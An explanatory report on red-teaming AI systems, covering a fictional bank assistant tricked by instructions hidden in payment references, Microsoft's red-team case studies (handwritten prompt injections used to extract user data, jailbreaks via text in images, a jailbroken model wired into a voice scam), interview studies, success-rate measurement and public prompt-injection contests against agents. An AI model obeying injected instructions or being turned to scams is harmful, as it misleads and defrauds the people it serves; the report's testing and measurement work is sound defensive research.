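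| Impact | The customer rings a fraudster, believing that the number is the bank's |
| Frequency | 12 of 50 attempts; 0 of 50 with an ordinary reference |
| Severity | High |
| Proposed repair | Withhold payment references from the model unless the customer asks about one; block telephone numbers that are not on an approved list |
| Owner and deadline | Head of the app team, before launch |

The developers could instead have added a line to the standing instructions telling the model to ignore commands in payment references, which would probably have made the failure rarer. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that anyone who gives a model untrusted text must assume that it could produce any output. The list of approved numbers is a more reliable fix because it works even when the model follows such a command.

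A second tester checks the repair. He runs the original attack 300 times without a failure, which makes a failure rate of 1% or more unlikely, though a rarer failure could remain. He also tries new wordings and other places to hide an instruction, and makes sure that the assistant can still tell customers who has paid them.

Finally, the developers turn the attack into a regression test, which runs automatically whenever someone changes the assistant and shows whether an old fault has returned. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) announced RAMPART, an open-source tool that lets engineers write such tests for AI agents. Because an attack may succeed only some of the time, RAMPART can run a test repeatedly and apply a pass mark. In Microsoft's example, an action must be safe in at least 80% of runs.

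That pass mark would be much too low for the bank. If the unrepaired assistant's true failure rate were 24%, as the 12 failures in 50 suggest, it would pass a 20-run test with a pass mark of 80% about 46% of the time. If the bank required all 20 runs to be safe, the assistant would pass about 0.4% of the time.

### Microsoft's first 100 products

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe more than 80 red-teaming operations, which covered over 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. According to the security news site SC Media, apps and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plug-ins 16% and "copilots", Microsoft's name for AI assistants, 15%. About three-quarters of the products were therefore built around a model rather than being models themselves, which makes this account more useful to a deployer than most developers' reports.

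One of the main lessons is that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and sometimes better. Academic researchers have put much effort into methods that calculate an effective attack from a model's internal workings. These methods need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial products don't allow. Microsoft's testers had more success combining basic techniques against several parts of an application. In one operation, they used handwritten prompt injections to learn which internal functions an application had, then got it to write a script that used those functions to extract private user data.

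The paper includes five case studies. In one, a model that accepts both text and images usually refused text requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when similar requests appeared as words in an image. In another, the team wanted to know whether a voice scam could be automated, a danger no benchmark covered. They connected a jailbroken model to speech software and built a system that could talk a person through a scam.

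Two of the cases involve no attacker. In one, testers held long conversations with a chatbot while playing people in distress, such as someone who had lost a relative or talked of self-harm. Microsoft was working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for judging the replies. In the other, the team asked an image generator for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender, to see which roles it gave to men and women. They generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled them by hand, but the paper includes four sample images and no totals.

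The fifth case is the video-processing application with the outdated component, which the product's developers updated and isolated from the network. This is the only one of the five cases for which Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a repair. Microsoft's red team is responsible only for identifying risks, and product teams develop the mitigations, so its paper naturally covers finding failures more than fixing them.

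The paper describes repeated repair in general terms. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of red teaming and mitigation, called "break-fix cycles", because a repair can introduce new risks. The aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain, and Bullwinkel and colleagues do not expect the cycles to make any system completely safe. They concede that jailbreaking most models still costs little.

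Admissions like this make the paper more believable, because Microsoft sells many of the products concerned. The paper is much weaker as evidence of results, because it presents five examples selected from more than 80 operations and does not report how many operations found a serious failure, how many failures the product teams fixed or whether any launch was delayed.

### Outside testers and newer programmes

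The programme has since grown. According to its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft carried out more than 100 red-team operations in 2025 alone, and its testing grew 1.5 times. The company also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. The two periods differ, and one operation can cover several products, but the central red team can have examined only a small share of the products and features reviewed. It concentrates on new and high-impact technologies, while product teams make their own assessments.

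Microsoft also pays for outside help. Over the year covered by the report, it worked with ten firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government research institutes that specialise in severe dangers such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

In July 2026 Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA). *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes it as a way to draw on universities and regional experts. The alliance has two parts. In the first, Microsoft has made unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents to support safety research they were already doing. The second is a network of specialists who will take part in red teaming where Microsoft's staff lack knowledge of a language, culture or technical field. Microsoft was still building this network when it made the announcement.

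The gifts are modest. A lab at the University of Washington received $25,000, as Pistorius (2026) reports, and NYU (2026) announced the same amount for its Alignment Research Group, which studies the longer-term effects of highly capable AI. Because the money comes without conditions, Microsoft cannot use it to dictate what the labs find, and the labs do not have to test a Microsoft product. Membership of the alliance is therefore not evidence that outsiders have examined any particular application.

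OpenAI's current programme is closer to conventional security testing. In November 2026 OpenAI said it was planning its next "security sprint", in which its staff and researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, will use OpenAI's models to attack the company's systems. Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reports that OpenAI also raised its rewards for outsiders who report security flaws, to up to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical ones. A bounty encourages independent testers to look for flaws, but they choose where to look, and flaws that pay well will attract more of them than a chatbot's poor advice. The announcement contained no findings because the sprint had not yet taken place.

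### Whom the researchers interviewed

Ren and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked in or close to red teaming in China. They recruited participants through professional and social networks and referrals from earlier interviewees. The group included testers at technology companies, testers at firms that sell red teaming, engineers who did red teaming alongside their main job, a product manager and five university researchers. More than half had less than a year's experience, and only two were women. The interviews lasted 46 minutes on average, excluding two early ones used to refine the questions. The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

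The second study, *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), is about people who build or use red-teaming datasets, which are collections of prompts or conversations designed to make models misbehave. The researchers searched public repositories, identified 107 suitable people and invited 76, of whom 22 agreed to be interviewed. Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and one was still at high school. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry accepted. Before each interview, the researchers read the person's published papers and datasets, where these existed, so they could ask about particular decisions instead of relying on general recollections.

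These samples are small, but not unusually so. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies handle fairness, privacy, safety and similar concerns, and found that interview studies had 27 participants on average. Only nine of the 161 included anyone from Asia, so the Chinese interviews cover a neglected region, but there is little to compare them with. Some of what the interviewees describe may depend on Chinese regulation or working culture.

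A review by Deng and colleagues found that practitioners, most often studied in the United States and Europe, lacked training and had uneven support from their organisations. Several of the reviewers work at Microsoft Research, so the criticism does not come only from academics. Neither interview study can show how common a problem is. Volunteers may have more complaints or more enthusiasm for the work than their colleagues, and the interviewers did not hear from the managers whom the volunteers criticised.

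### Arriving late, with little power

Ren and colleagues report that red teaming often began after the software had been built (11 interviewees) and sometimes just before release (4). By that stage, a serious finding means expensive rework and possibly a missed launch date. When a company refuses or delays the changes needed to address a finding, the researchers call this "organisational resistance".

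One tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the "blue team", the defenders, win to avoid trouble later. Another had tested weather prediction software. His team found a way into the underlying system and could pause the sensors that supplied it with data. Managers at first found the team's fake disaster reports amusing and thought of using them for publicity. When they realised how serious the flaw was, they ordered the team to stop. "They want the blue team to win," he told the researchers. He said the defenders had no way to repair the flaw.

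The imbalance sometimes showed in the staffing. One government project had six junior testers and seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. People in such positions would find it hard to insist on a delay even if the rules allowed it.

Microsoft describes the same timing problem in its post about RAMPART. By the time a red team raises a design problem, the company writes, "the system is largely built", and fixing it means returning to the design stage. Microsoft had a reason to stress this, because the post also promotes a second tool, Clarity, which questions a team's design before anyone writes code. Still, a company with an established red team and testers in much weaker positions give the same account, which is fairly good evidence that late testing is a real difficulty and not only a problem at badly run firms.

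There is less evidence on how much authority red teams have over launches. The interviews show that managers put pressure on testers, but not who had the formal power to stop a launch. Microsoft's count of nearly 2,500 reviews does not show how many delayed or changed a release. None of the six early exercises stopped a release. Together with the interviews, this makes it plausible that red teams seldom have much say over launch dates, but nobody has measured how often they are overruled.

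Like Majumdar and colleagues, Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams throughout development, partly because developers then have less to defend. Neither study compared early and late involvement. An early red team could still meet resistance if its findings threaten a feature a senior manager wants.

### Testing to a list

Some organisations accept red teaming but address only the worst harms, or those most likely to attract a regulator's attention. Ren and colleagues call this "organisational mediocracy". One expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would use them. At a social media company, four people divided a keyword list among themselves and discussed nothing beyond it. An engineer at an online retailer said that her company was content to be second to last in the industry for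 AI safety, as long as it was not last. She reasoned that regulators were unlikely to single the company out, and that being the safest would spoil the customers' experience.

Companies are unlikely to be this candid in their own reports, which is a good reason to value anonymous interviews. But this is one employee's description of her company's motives. The evidence on keyword lists is firmer because two people in different organisations described the same practice. A company can easily use a list to show that it has done something, but a tester who works only from the list will miss harmful advice that contains none of the listed words.

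The third obstacle is "organisational inertia", in which a red team finds little because its circumstances discourage a thorough search. One interviewee thought testers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to look for faults in places the developers had already considered. Another recalled a manager who told the team to use their imaginations and avoid any attack documented online, because the engineers would already have fixed it.

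Microsoft's experience suggests that this manager was wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend prioritising simple techniques because real attackers are more likely to use them. Regression tests exist because old faults come back, and a team that tries only new attacks cannot tell whether its old repairs still work.

Lists and familiar attacks draw testers' attention away from ordinary users, whom Microsoft's team regards as important. Few of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed used research on real users to decide what to test. When asked whom they were trying to protect, interviewees gave vague answers, such as teenagers or people who easily believe others. One team did survey its users and found that older people who had received false information from an AI weather service were unlikely to trust it again. Another team, developing a therapy application, consulted psychologists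 about its questionnaires. The questionnaires were sound, but users became confused or impatient when an AI system administered them, which expertise in therapy had not been enough to predict.

Microsoft's testers also mostly imitate ordinary users instead of observing them. A tester who pretends to be in distress chooses words for a purpose and knows that nothing depends on the answer. The bank's debt adviser has heard how people in debt talk and would imitate them better than a security specialist, but might still overlook a customer who hides the problem.

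### Deciding what counts as harm

Counting failures requires a definition of failure. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that this definition often came from whoever had built an earlier dataset. Ten of their 22 interviewees reused existing datasets and usually adopted their definitions of harm. One researcher, however, removed 100 copyright-related prompts from a well-known benchmark because he disagreed with how its creators had labelled them.

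People who made their own datasets had to decide what to include and how to categorise it. One team collecting examples of social stigma kept those that looked reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States. Another defined 22 categories of harm before it began testing. A third took real conversations in which users had tried to misuse a chatbot, then sorted them into six types. Setting categories in advance makes tests easier to plan and compare, but can miss unexpected problems. Sorting afterwards can catch these, but depends more on the judgement of the person doing it.

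Individual responses were also hard to judge. A model might refuse a request in its first sentence and then answer it anyway. It might give made-up instructions for building a bomb, and the researcher then had to decide whether answering at all was harmful. One interviewee was unsure how to classify questions about smoking cannabis because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked. Two people who report attack success rates may therefore have counted different things.

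Nineteen of the 22 tested only single messages rather than conversations. Most also saw red teaming as a search through the enormous range of possible prompts, and valued covering as much of it as they could. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues argue that this approach leaves out the setting in which people use a product, the way harm can build up over a conversation, and differences between users. Their criticism applies to the people they interviewed, who mainly wanted to compare models or attack methods. It applies less to Microsoft's product team, which tests particular applications and includes long conversations. Still, a bank that downloads one of these datasets will probably find few prompts that resemble its customers' messages.

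Access to expertise also differed. None of the 22 interviewees had worked with anyone from outside computer science on red teaming, although several thought it would help. Microsoft's team had brought in subject specialists for several operations because neither the testers nor an AI judge could assess some of the content. Money is one likely reason for the difference, since PhD students cannot easily afford to hire specialists such as chemists. Academic researchers also depend on companies for access to models. One interviewee reported that OpenAI had cut off his laboratory's access after its red teaming triggered the company's rules against harmful content.

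### How far testers trust automation

Company and practitioner accounts differ most over automated tools. Microsoft developed PyRIT, an open-source tool that generates attacks, varies them and scores the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that it led to a major shift in their work, from fully manual testing to testing supported by automation. It lets them cover more risks and repeat an attack often enough to estimate how likely a failure is. Ren and colleagues report the views of 15 red teamers on tools. Eleven had high hopes for automation but did not rely on the tools available. They complained that the tools were inaccurate, performed poorly or did not suit their needs.

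Both accounts could be true. Microsoft's engineers built PyRIT for their own work and can change it when it doesn't meet their needs, whereas a small team has to use a tool as it is. Microsoft also has an interest in the success of PyRIT, which it gives to other developers. The interviewees may have tried different products, and tools have had time to improve since then.

Even people who need automation have doubts about it. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had helped run a competition that produced more than two million conversations, far too many for people to read. Others used language models as judges but found that the same response could receive different scores. Eight of the 22 interviewees included some human checking, often by students or colleagues, and most had no particular criteria for choosing the checkers.

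Microsoft's reports share the interviewees' reservations about AI judges, although the company has little to gain by saying so. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider AI judges adequate for simple tasks, such as spotting hate speech, but less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine. The 2026 transparency report adds that Microsoft's own researchers found "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics and in the use of one AI system to judge another. The bank can reasonably use software to repeat the payment-reference attack 300 times, because a program can check whether the false telephone number appeared, but a person should also judge whether a reply to a suicidal customer was safe.

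### The strain of disturbing material

Testers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed had to examine violent, pornographic and otherwise disturbing output, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support. Some testers relied on each other. One said that staff had to take responsibility for their own mental health, and another compared long sessions of labelling harmful content to sitting through a psychological experiment for an hour or two. The burden seemed heaviest for people who worked with images and video. The team developing the therapy application did arrange counselling, though this was for members of the public who tested it and showed signs of distress.

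One of the two women in the study said her company had gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Men who found the work upsetting had left or moved to other tasks, and managers regarded women as more stable and less likely to resign. Ren and colleagues see this as part of a wider pattern in which junior and marginalised staff do the least pleasant work. Similar findings about social media content moderators make the pattern credible, but only one interviewee described this particular shift.

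Bullwinkel and colleagues also write that red teams need procedures that let testers stop when necessary and resources to support their mental health, and that Microsoft draws on research into wellbeing when it designs its own. They do not report how often Microsoft's testers use these measures or what they think of them. Ren and colleagues interviewed testers about their experience, but at other companies, so the interviews cannot show whether Microsoft's measures work.

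## Measurements and experiments: what success rates show and who finds more failures

A team that counts failures can compare two models, or the same application before and after a repair. The usual measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts judged successful ÷ attempts made.

The fictional bank's assistant gave out a fraudster's telephone number in 12 of 50 attempts, a success rate of 24% for the attack. Both counts depend on decisions that readers of the result may never see, such as what the testers tried and who decided whether an attempt had worked.

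### Comparing two rates

A similar problem arises in medical trials, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. Suppose 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. If researchers followed patients on the new treatment for two years and those on the old one for three, nobody could tell from these figures which treatment was better, however many patients took part.

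People who compare success rates usually want to know the probability that a certain kind of attack will succeed, which each rate estimates from the attempts in one test. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that comparing two rates is meaningful if the rates estimate comparable quantities (conceptual coherence) and measure them accurately (measurement validity).

To check these conditions, a reader needs to know five things about each test. The table lists them for the bank's test of instructions hidden in payment references.

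| Element | The bank's choice | A choice that would make another team's rate hard to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria | The assistant gives the customer a false telephone number | Any misleading advice counts |
| Distribution of goals | The frauds that worry the bank most | Mostly frauds that are easy to carry out |
| Conditions | An outsider who cannot log in; filters on | A logged-in customer; filters off |
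| Aggregation | Every conversation counts separately | A goal counts as achieved if any of 50 conversations succeeds |
| Judge | A program that looks for the false number | A language model that reads the whole reply |

A poor choice of test requests can make a success rate almost meaningless. One widely cited study of jailbreaks used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' rules, and Meta's Llama 2 complied with 31% of them without any jailbreak. But one of the requests was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. A model that answered the other nine would be counted as unsafe even though it might have done nothing wrong.

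The conditions of a test include the instructions given to testers. In simulations by Feffer and colleagues, attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples of the unwanted behaviour and 14.4% when they did not. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they did not (18.7%). The examples and definitions came from five complete sets of real instructions, so other differences between the sets may explain part of these gaps. Even so, a team that publishes a success rate without its instructions omits a factor that could have changed the rate considerably.

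### How repeated attempts raise the rate

Suppose an attack on the bank's assistant has a 2% chance of working each time, and the attempts are independent. The probability that it works at least once in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

Two teams could test the same attack on the same assistant and accurately report success rates of 2% and 64%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two jailbreaks, with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the first, the original researchers generated 392 responses to each request, used software to pick the most promising one and then judged it. For the second, they judged a single response to each request. A request with a 1% chance of producing a harmful response on each try has a 98% chance of producing at least one in 392 tries. The first method may still be better, but we can't tell from these two percentages.

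The same study had concluded that some settings, such as a higher temperature, made models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on two versions of Llama 2, using 100 harmful requests and generating 49 responses to each request at each of 49 settings. The share of individual responses that counted as successful attacks stayed at about 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature.

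A simplified example with two requests shows how this can happen. At a low temperature, the model complies with the first request 40% of the time and never with the second, for an average of 20%. In 49 tries at each, it will almost certainly comply with the first at least once, so it complies at least once with half of the requests. At a higher temperature, the rates are 35% and 5%. The average is still 20%, but the model now has a 92% chance of complying with the second request at least once, so the expected share of requests it complies with at least once rises to about 96%. A typical response is no more dangerous, but the model has a small chance on each try of complying with a request it used to refuse every time.

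Chouldechova and colleagues also put the 160 requests from the jailbreak study to Llama 2 without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. In the original study, the best of 17 jailbreaks had a success rate of 88% on this model, and most were below 60%. The comparison is rough, because the two studies used different judges and many of the requests were fairly harmless. It still suggests that anyone who reports a new attack based on many attempts should show that it works better than repeating the request without it.

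The rate the bank should use depends on who it is worried about. A fraudster can send hundreds of one-penny payments and needs only one to work, so the bank needs to know the chance of at least one success. A customer in distress may ask for help only once, so the bank needs the rate per conversation.

### When the judge is wrong

The judge's mistakes also affect the rate. Let α be the true failure rate, *t* the proportion of real failures that the judge catches, and *f* the proportion of safe answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the reported rate will be

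*t*α + *f*(1 − α).

Suppose 1% of the bank assistant's answers are failures, and the judge misses 10% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the safe answers. The reported failure rate will be 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or about 5.9%, and roughly 85% of the flagged answers will be safe. If the developers then halve the true failure rate, the reported rate will fall only to 5.4%, and their manager may conclude that the repair hardly worked.

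A bank that knows how often its judge errs can estimate the true failure rate from the reported one. When failures are rare, however, the estimate is very sensitive to small mistakes about the judge's error rate. If the bank thought its judge wrongly flagged 4% of safe answers, when the real figure was 5%, it would estimate a failure rate of 2.2% instead of 1%.

Comparisons become unreliable when a judge makes different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge wrongly flags more of one system's safe answers and misses more of the other's failures, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. They also cite a real case in which the choice of judge reversed the result. One Claude model appeared less vulnerable than another under a judge based on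 fixed rules (24% against 40%), but more vulnerable when a language model was the judge (64% against 36%).

In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) first reviewed 76 research papers on red teaming. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the definition to the judging software.

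The researchers then collected 1,040 responses to the same attack from two of Meta's older models and gave them to eight automated judges. For one of the models, the reported success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge. One judge's labels showed the newer model to be less vulnerable than the older one, though this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Another judge's labels showed the newer model to be significantly more vulnerable. When the lead researcher labelled the responses herself, the attack's success rates on the two models were similar, at 4.2% and 5.0%.

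The judges disagreed for several reasons. One had no category for misinformation, so it missed many fake news stories. It also wrongly flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. Another judge scored harm from 1 to 5, which gave a success rate of 4.6% if a score of 3 was enough and 1.3% if only a 5 counted. The human labels are also imperfect, because they came from one person, who could not check every claim in the responses.

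The eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but most of those were clear refusals. Of the 48 responses that the researcher labelled as successful attacks, 39 were among the 112 on which the judges disagreed. A judge can therefore do well overall and still be unreliable on the responses that determine the success rate. Large differences between attacks were much more reliable. All eight judges gave a second attack a higher success rate than the first, by between 58 and 91 percentage points.

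The AI company Reflection checked its own judge in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Three people labelled each of 600 responses, for example as an answer or a refusal, and the judge agreed with the majority 91.5% of the time, a respectable rate given that the people did not always agree with each other. By the judge's labels, Reflection's Beam model failed to turn away 11.1% of harmful requests. The judge's disagreement with people, at about 8.5%, could shift that figure noticeably, although its errors may partly cancel out. Reflection also counted any attempt at an answer as a failure, even if the model left out the dangerous details, so the true share of harmful answers may be lower.

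### What a clean sample shows about ordinary use

Suppose the bank draws 300 conversations at random from a month of normal use, checks each one carefully and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were *p*, the probability of finding none would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the bank can be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 1%. More generally, the 95% upper bound after *n* conversations with no failures is about 3/*n*.

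Three hundred unsuccessful attempts by a red team do not justify the same conclusion. The calculation works for the random sample because every conversation that month had the same chance of being selected. Red teamers choose attempts they expect to cause trouble, and they change course after each reply. A skilled team will make the assistant fail far more often than customers do, but a team with no Polish speakers may miss a fault that Polish-speaking customers meet every day. The bank does not know how the attempts relate to ordinary conversations, so it cannot use the red team's success rate to work out how often the assistant fails in ordinary use.

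The 300 repetitions of the payment-reference attack after the repair do support such a bound, but only for one wording of that attack against one version of the assistant.

A random sample can easily miss rare cases. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a fraudster, there is a 97% chance that a sample of 300 contains none. Such a sample would give the bank good evidence that few of its conversations go wrong, but the bank would still need the red team to find out what the assistant does when a fraudster uses it.

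### People against software

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, by Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), compares manual and automated attacks on language models. It uses data from Crucible, a public website where people try to defeat protected models, often by extracting a secret. The researchers' company, Dreadnode, developed the site. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used automation and 47.6% of those they attempted entirely by hand.

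For these percentages, Mulla and colleagues counted each combination of a user and a challenge as a success if the user ever solved the challenge, however many attempts it took. Across the whole site, only 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded.

Automated sessions also contained far more attempts, averaging 472.5 compared with 8.0 for manual sessions. If each independent attempt had a 2% chance of success, eight attempts would produce at least one success about 15% of the time, and 472 would almost always do so. This calculation is only an illustration, because Crucible's challenges varied greatly in difficulty and its users learned as they went along. But much of the advantage of automation could come from making more attempts rather than having better ideas. That is still a real advantage, because software will keep going long after a person has given up.

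Users also decided whether to automate. Those who wrote programs may have been more skilled or more determined than those who typed a few messages and left, which would exaggerate the benefit of automation. But the overall figures could also understate the benefit. Mulla and colleagues point out that people have little reason to automate a challenge they can solve by hand in five minutes, so automation was more common on hard challenges, which fewer people solve by any method.

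Another difficulty is that the researchers could not see how people worked, so they inferred it from evidence such as the timing and number of messages. They first labelled sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. The manual group therefore included many people who lost interest after a few messages, which lowered its success rate.

Mulla and colleagues sensibly recommend that people come up with promising ideas and then use software to explore variations, but their data do not establish that this works best. Users who relied on automation alone solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who combined it with manual work solved 63.1%, perhaps because people combined the methods when a challenge proved difficult. Successful manual attempts took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, though people may have solved the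 easier challenges manually.

A fairer experiment would randomly assign testers of similar ability to work by hand or with software, give them the same application and the same number of hours, and count the different failures each group found. It would also need to include failures that are hard to recognise. Crucible's challenges are ones where software can check automatically whether a user has succeeded, so its results don't show whether software would be better than the bank's debt adviser at noticing that a reply might make a desperate customer feel worse.

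### Public contests

Public contests bring in many more testers than a company could employ. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces the public testing of generative AI to military and security practice and to technology companies' earlier efforts to involve users in checking their systems' security. The best-known early example is the 2023 exercise at DEF CON. Data & Society's *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023) describes it as an experiment in lowering the technical skill needed to take part. Schwartz and colleagues see a benefit in this, because members of the public may notice failures in cultural or linguistic settings that experts would not think to test. However, an open event cannot show whether the public finds more failures than experts, because nobody gives the two groups equal time or the same targets.

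Later contests have produced more detailed figures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week contest run by the security company Gray Swan. The 464 participants tried prompt injection against 13 models working as agents on tasks such as handling emails or editing code. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a particular harmful action and gave the user no sign of it.

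The participants succeeded 8,648 times in 271,588 attempts, a rate of 3.2%. They could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and 12.8% of the 67,634 responses they submitted were successes. The results for individual models also depend on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, failed in 0.5% of attempts, but participants defeated it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant, failed in 8.5% of attempts and in all 37 scenarios.

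The ranking is probably more reliable than the rates, because the organisers hid the models' names, most models faced between 130 and 160 different people, and the order changed little during the contest. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly what action to aim for, which a real attacker usually would not. But successes kept accumulating at a roughly constant rate, so a more persistent group would probably have found more. All the models have since been superseded, so a bank choosing a provider today would need newer results.

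The organisers also reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. Those that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked against the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked against Claude Opus 4.5. A team that tests a strong model with attacks developed on weak ones may therefore get a low success rate that is little evidence of safety.

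CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* makes a related argument for contests. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, took part in the research. CAISI notes that models become more resistant to known attacks, so tests have to keep changing, as real attackers do. It also thinks contests can help users compare the risks of different models. AI companies have an interest in that comparison. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the contest paper, and AI companies were among the sponsors.

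Rates from different contests are hard to compare. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes another contest, in which more than 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks on agents built with 22 models succeeded, a little over 3%. The organisers then built a benchmark from the data, on which the success rate was close to 100%. The contest figure includes every idea that participants tried, while a benchmark can consist of the most effective attacks. In a third contest, Gray Swan required an attack to succeed in every one of several test cases, which excludes lucky results. Participants managed this in 4,389 of 64,844 submissions, or 6.8%. This is higher than the 3.2% in the prompt-injection contest despite the stricter rule, partly because the organisers divided by submissions and not by all attempts.

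Gray Swan began its largest contest so far in October 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection provided $300,000 in prizes, compared with $40,000 for the earlier prompt-injection contest. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. Kahn wrote the article on the day the contest was announced, so it contains no success rates.

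Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn models had become much more robust since the company's first contest in 2024, and attacking them now took more technical skill. The best performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson thought fewer people were now able and willing to do the work, and that the company's community of about 15,000 would be shrinking if staff had not worked to keep it engaged. If success rates fall in future contests, the models may have improved, or the organisers may have set harder tasks and attracted fewer capable testers. Running the same models in two successive contests would help separate these explanations.

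### Scale's test of six models

In September 2026, Scale, which sells red teaming, tested six models on 1,849 human-written, single-message prompts about cyber misuse. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) published the results two months later in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*. A language model judged the responses and recorded a violation if the content was meant for attack and specific enough to act on. The worst model, which had open weights, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

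With 1,849 prompts, chance would move the 44% figure by only two or three percentage points. The judge could have been harsher on some models than on others, but it would have to misjudge a great many responses to produce a 28-point gap. The worst model therefore probably helped with these requests considerably more often than the closed ones did. A difference between two models that both score below 1% would be much less certain.

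The article serves as an advertisement for Scale, which does red teaming for AI developers, businesses and public bodies and benefits if readers decide that models need expert testing. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as an agent that can write and run code, and having security experts judge what it builds, but their published figures come from single messages and an AI judge. The figures may therefore underestimate what an attacker could get from a model over a longer session. Because the prompts were fixed in advance, the exercise resembled a benchmark as much as a red-team operation.

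The article is more useful on how to define a failure. Scale's graders rate the request before they read the response, because a harmless answer can make a dangerous request look innocent. They then assess how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. The same working code may be a moderate problem if the user wanted to check their own software and a critical one if they named a victim. Scale also counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure. A low violation rate can conceal such refusals, since a model that refused everything would score 0%. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* gives both rates for its own model, which refused 88.9% of harmful requests and answered 81.5% of harmless ones.

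### Does red teaming reduce later incidents?

No published study appears to have tested whether red-teamed applications go on to cause fewer AI incidents, although this is what a bank would most like to know. An AI incident is a recorded event in which an AI system directly or indirectly led to harm.

Supporters of red teaming often assume that it reduces the number of incidents. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* argues that finding and reducing risks before release makes bad actors less likely to exploit them. The reasoning is plausible, since a fraudster cannot use a fault that a bank has already fixed. But the number of incidents will hardly change if the fraudster can easily find another fault, or if the red team mostly finds problems that nobody would have run into.

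There is some evidence that developers can use red-team findings to change how a model behaves. Reflection trained Beam partly on attacks that had worked against earlier versions and on jailbreaks from Gray Swan and other suppliers. During one stage of safety training, the model's refusal rate for harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, but the rate at which it answered harmless requests fell by 10.5%. A later stage reversed most of that fall and about half of the rise in refusals. Reflection did not train a second model without the red-team material, so it is unclear how much the red teaming contributed. The figures also come from the company's own tests, not from experience with users.

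Comparing companies that use red teams with companies that do not would probably give a misleading answer about whether red teaming prevents incidents. Large developers do more red teaming, but they also have more users, more attackers and more journalists watching them, so they could easily have more recorded incidents even if the testing works. Counting the failures that companies disclose would be no better. The Tech Coalition warns against rewarding the companies that report the fewest failures, because this would discourage companies from looking for them.

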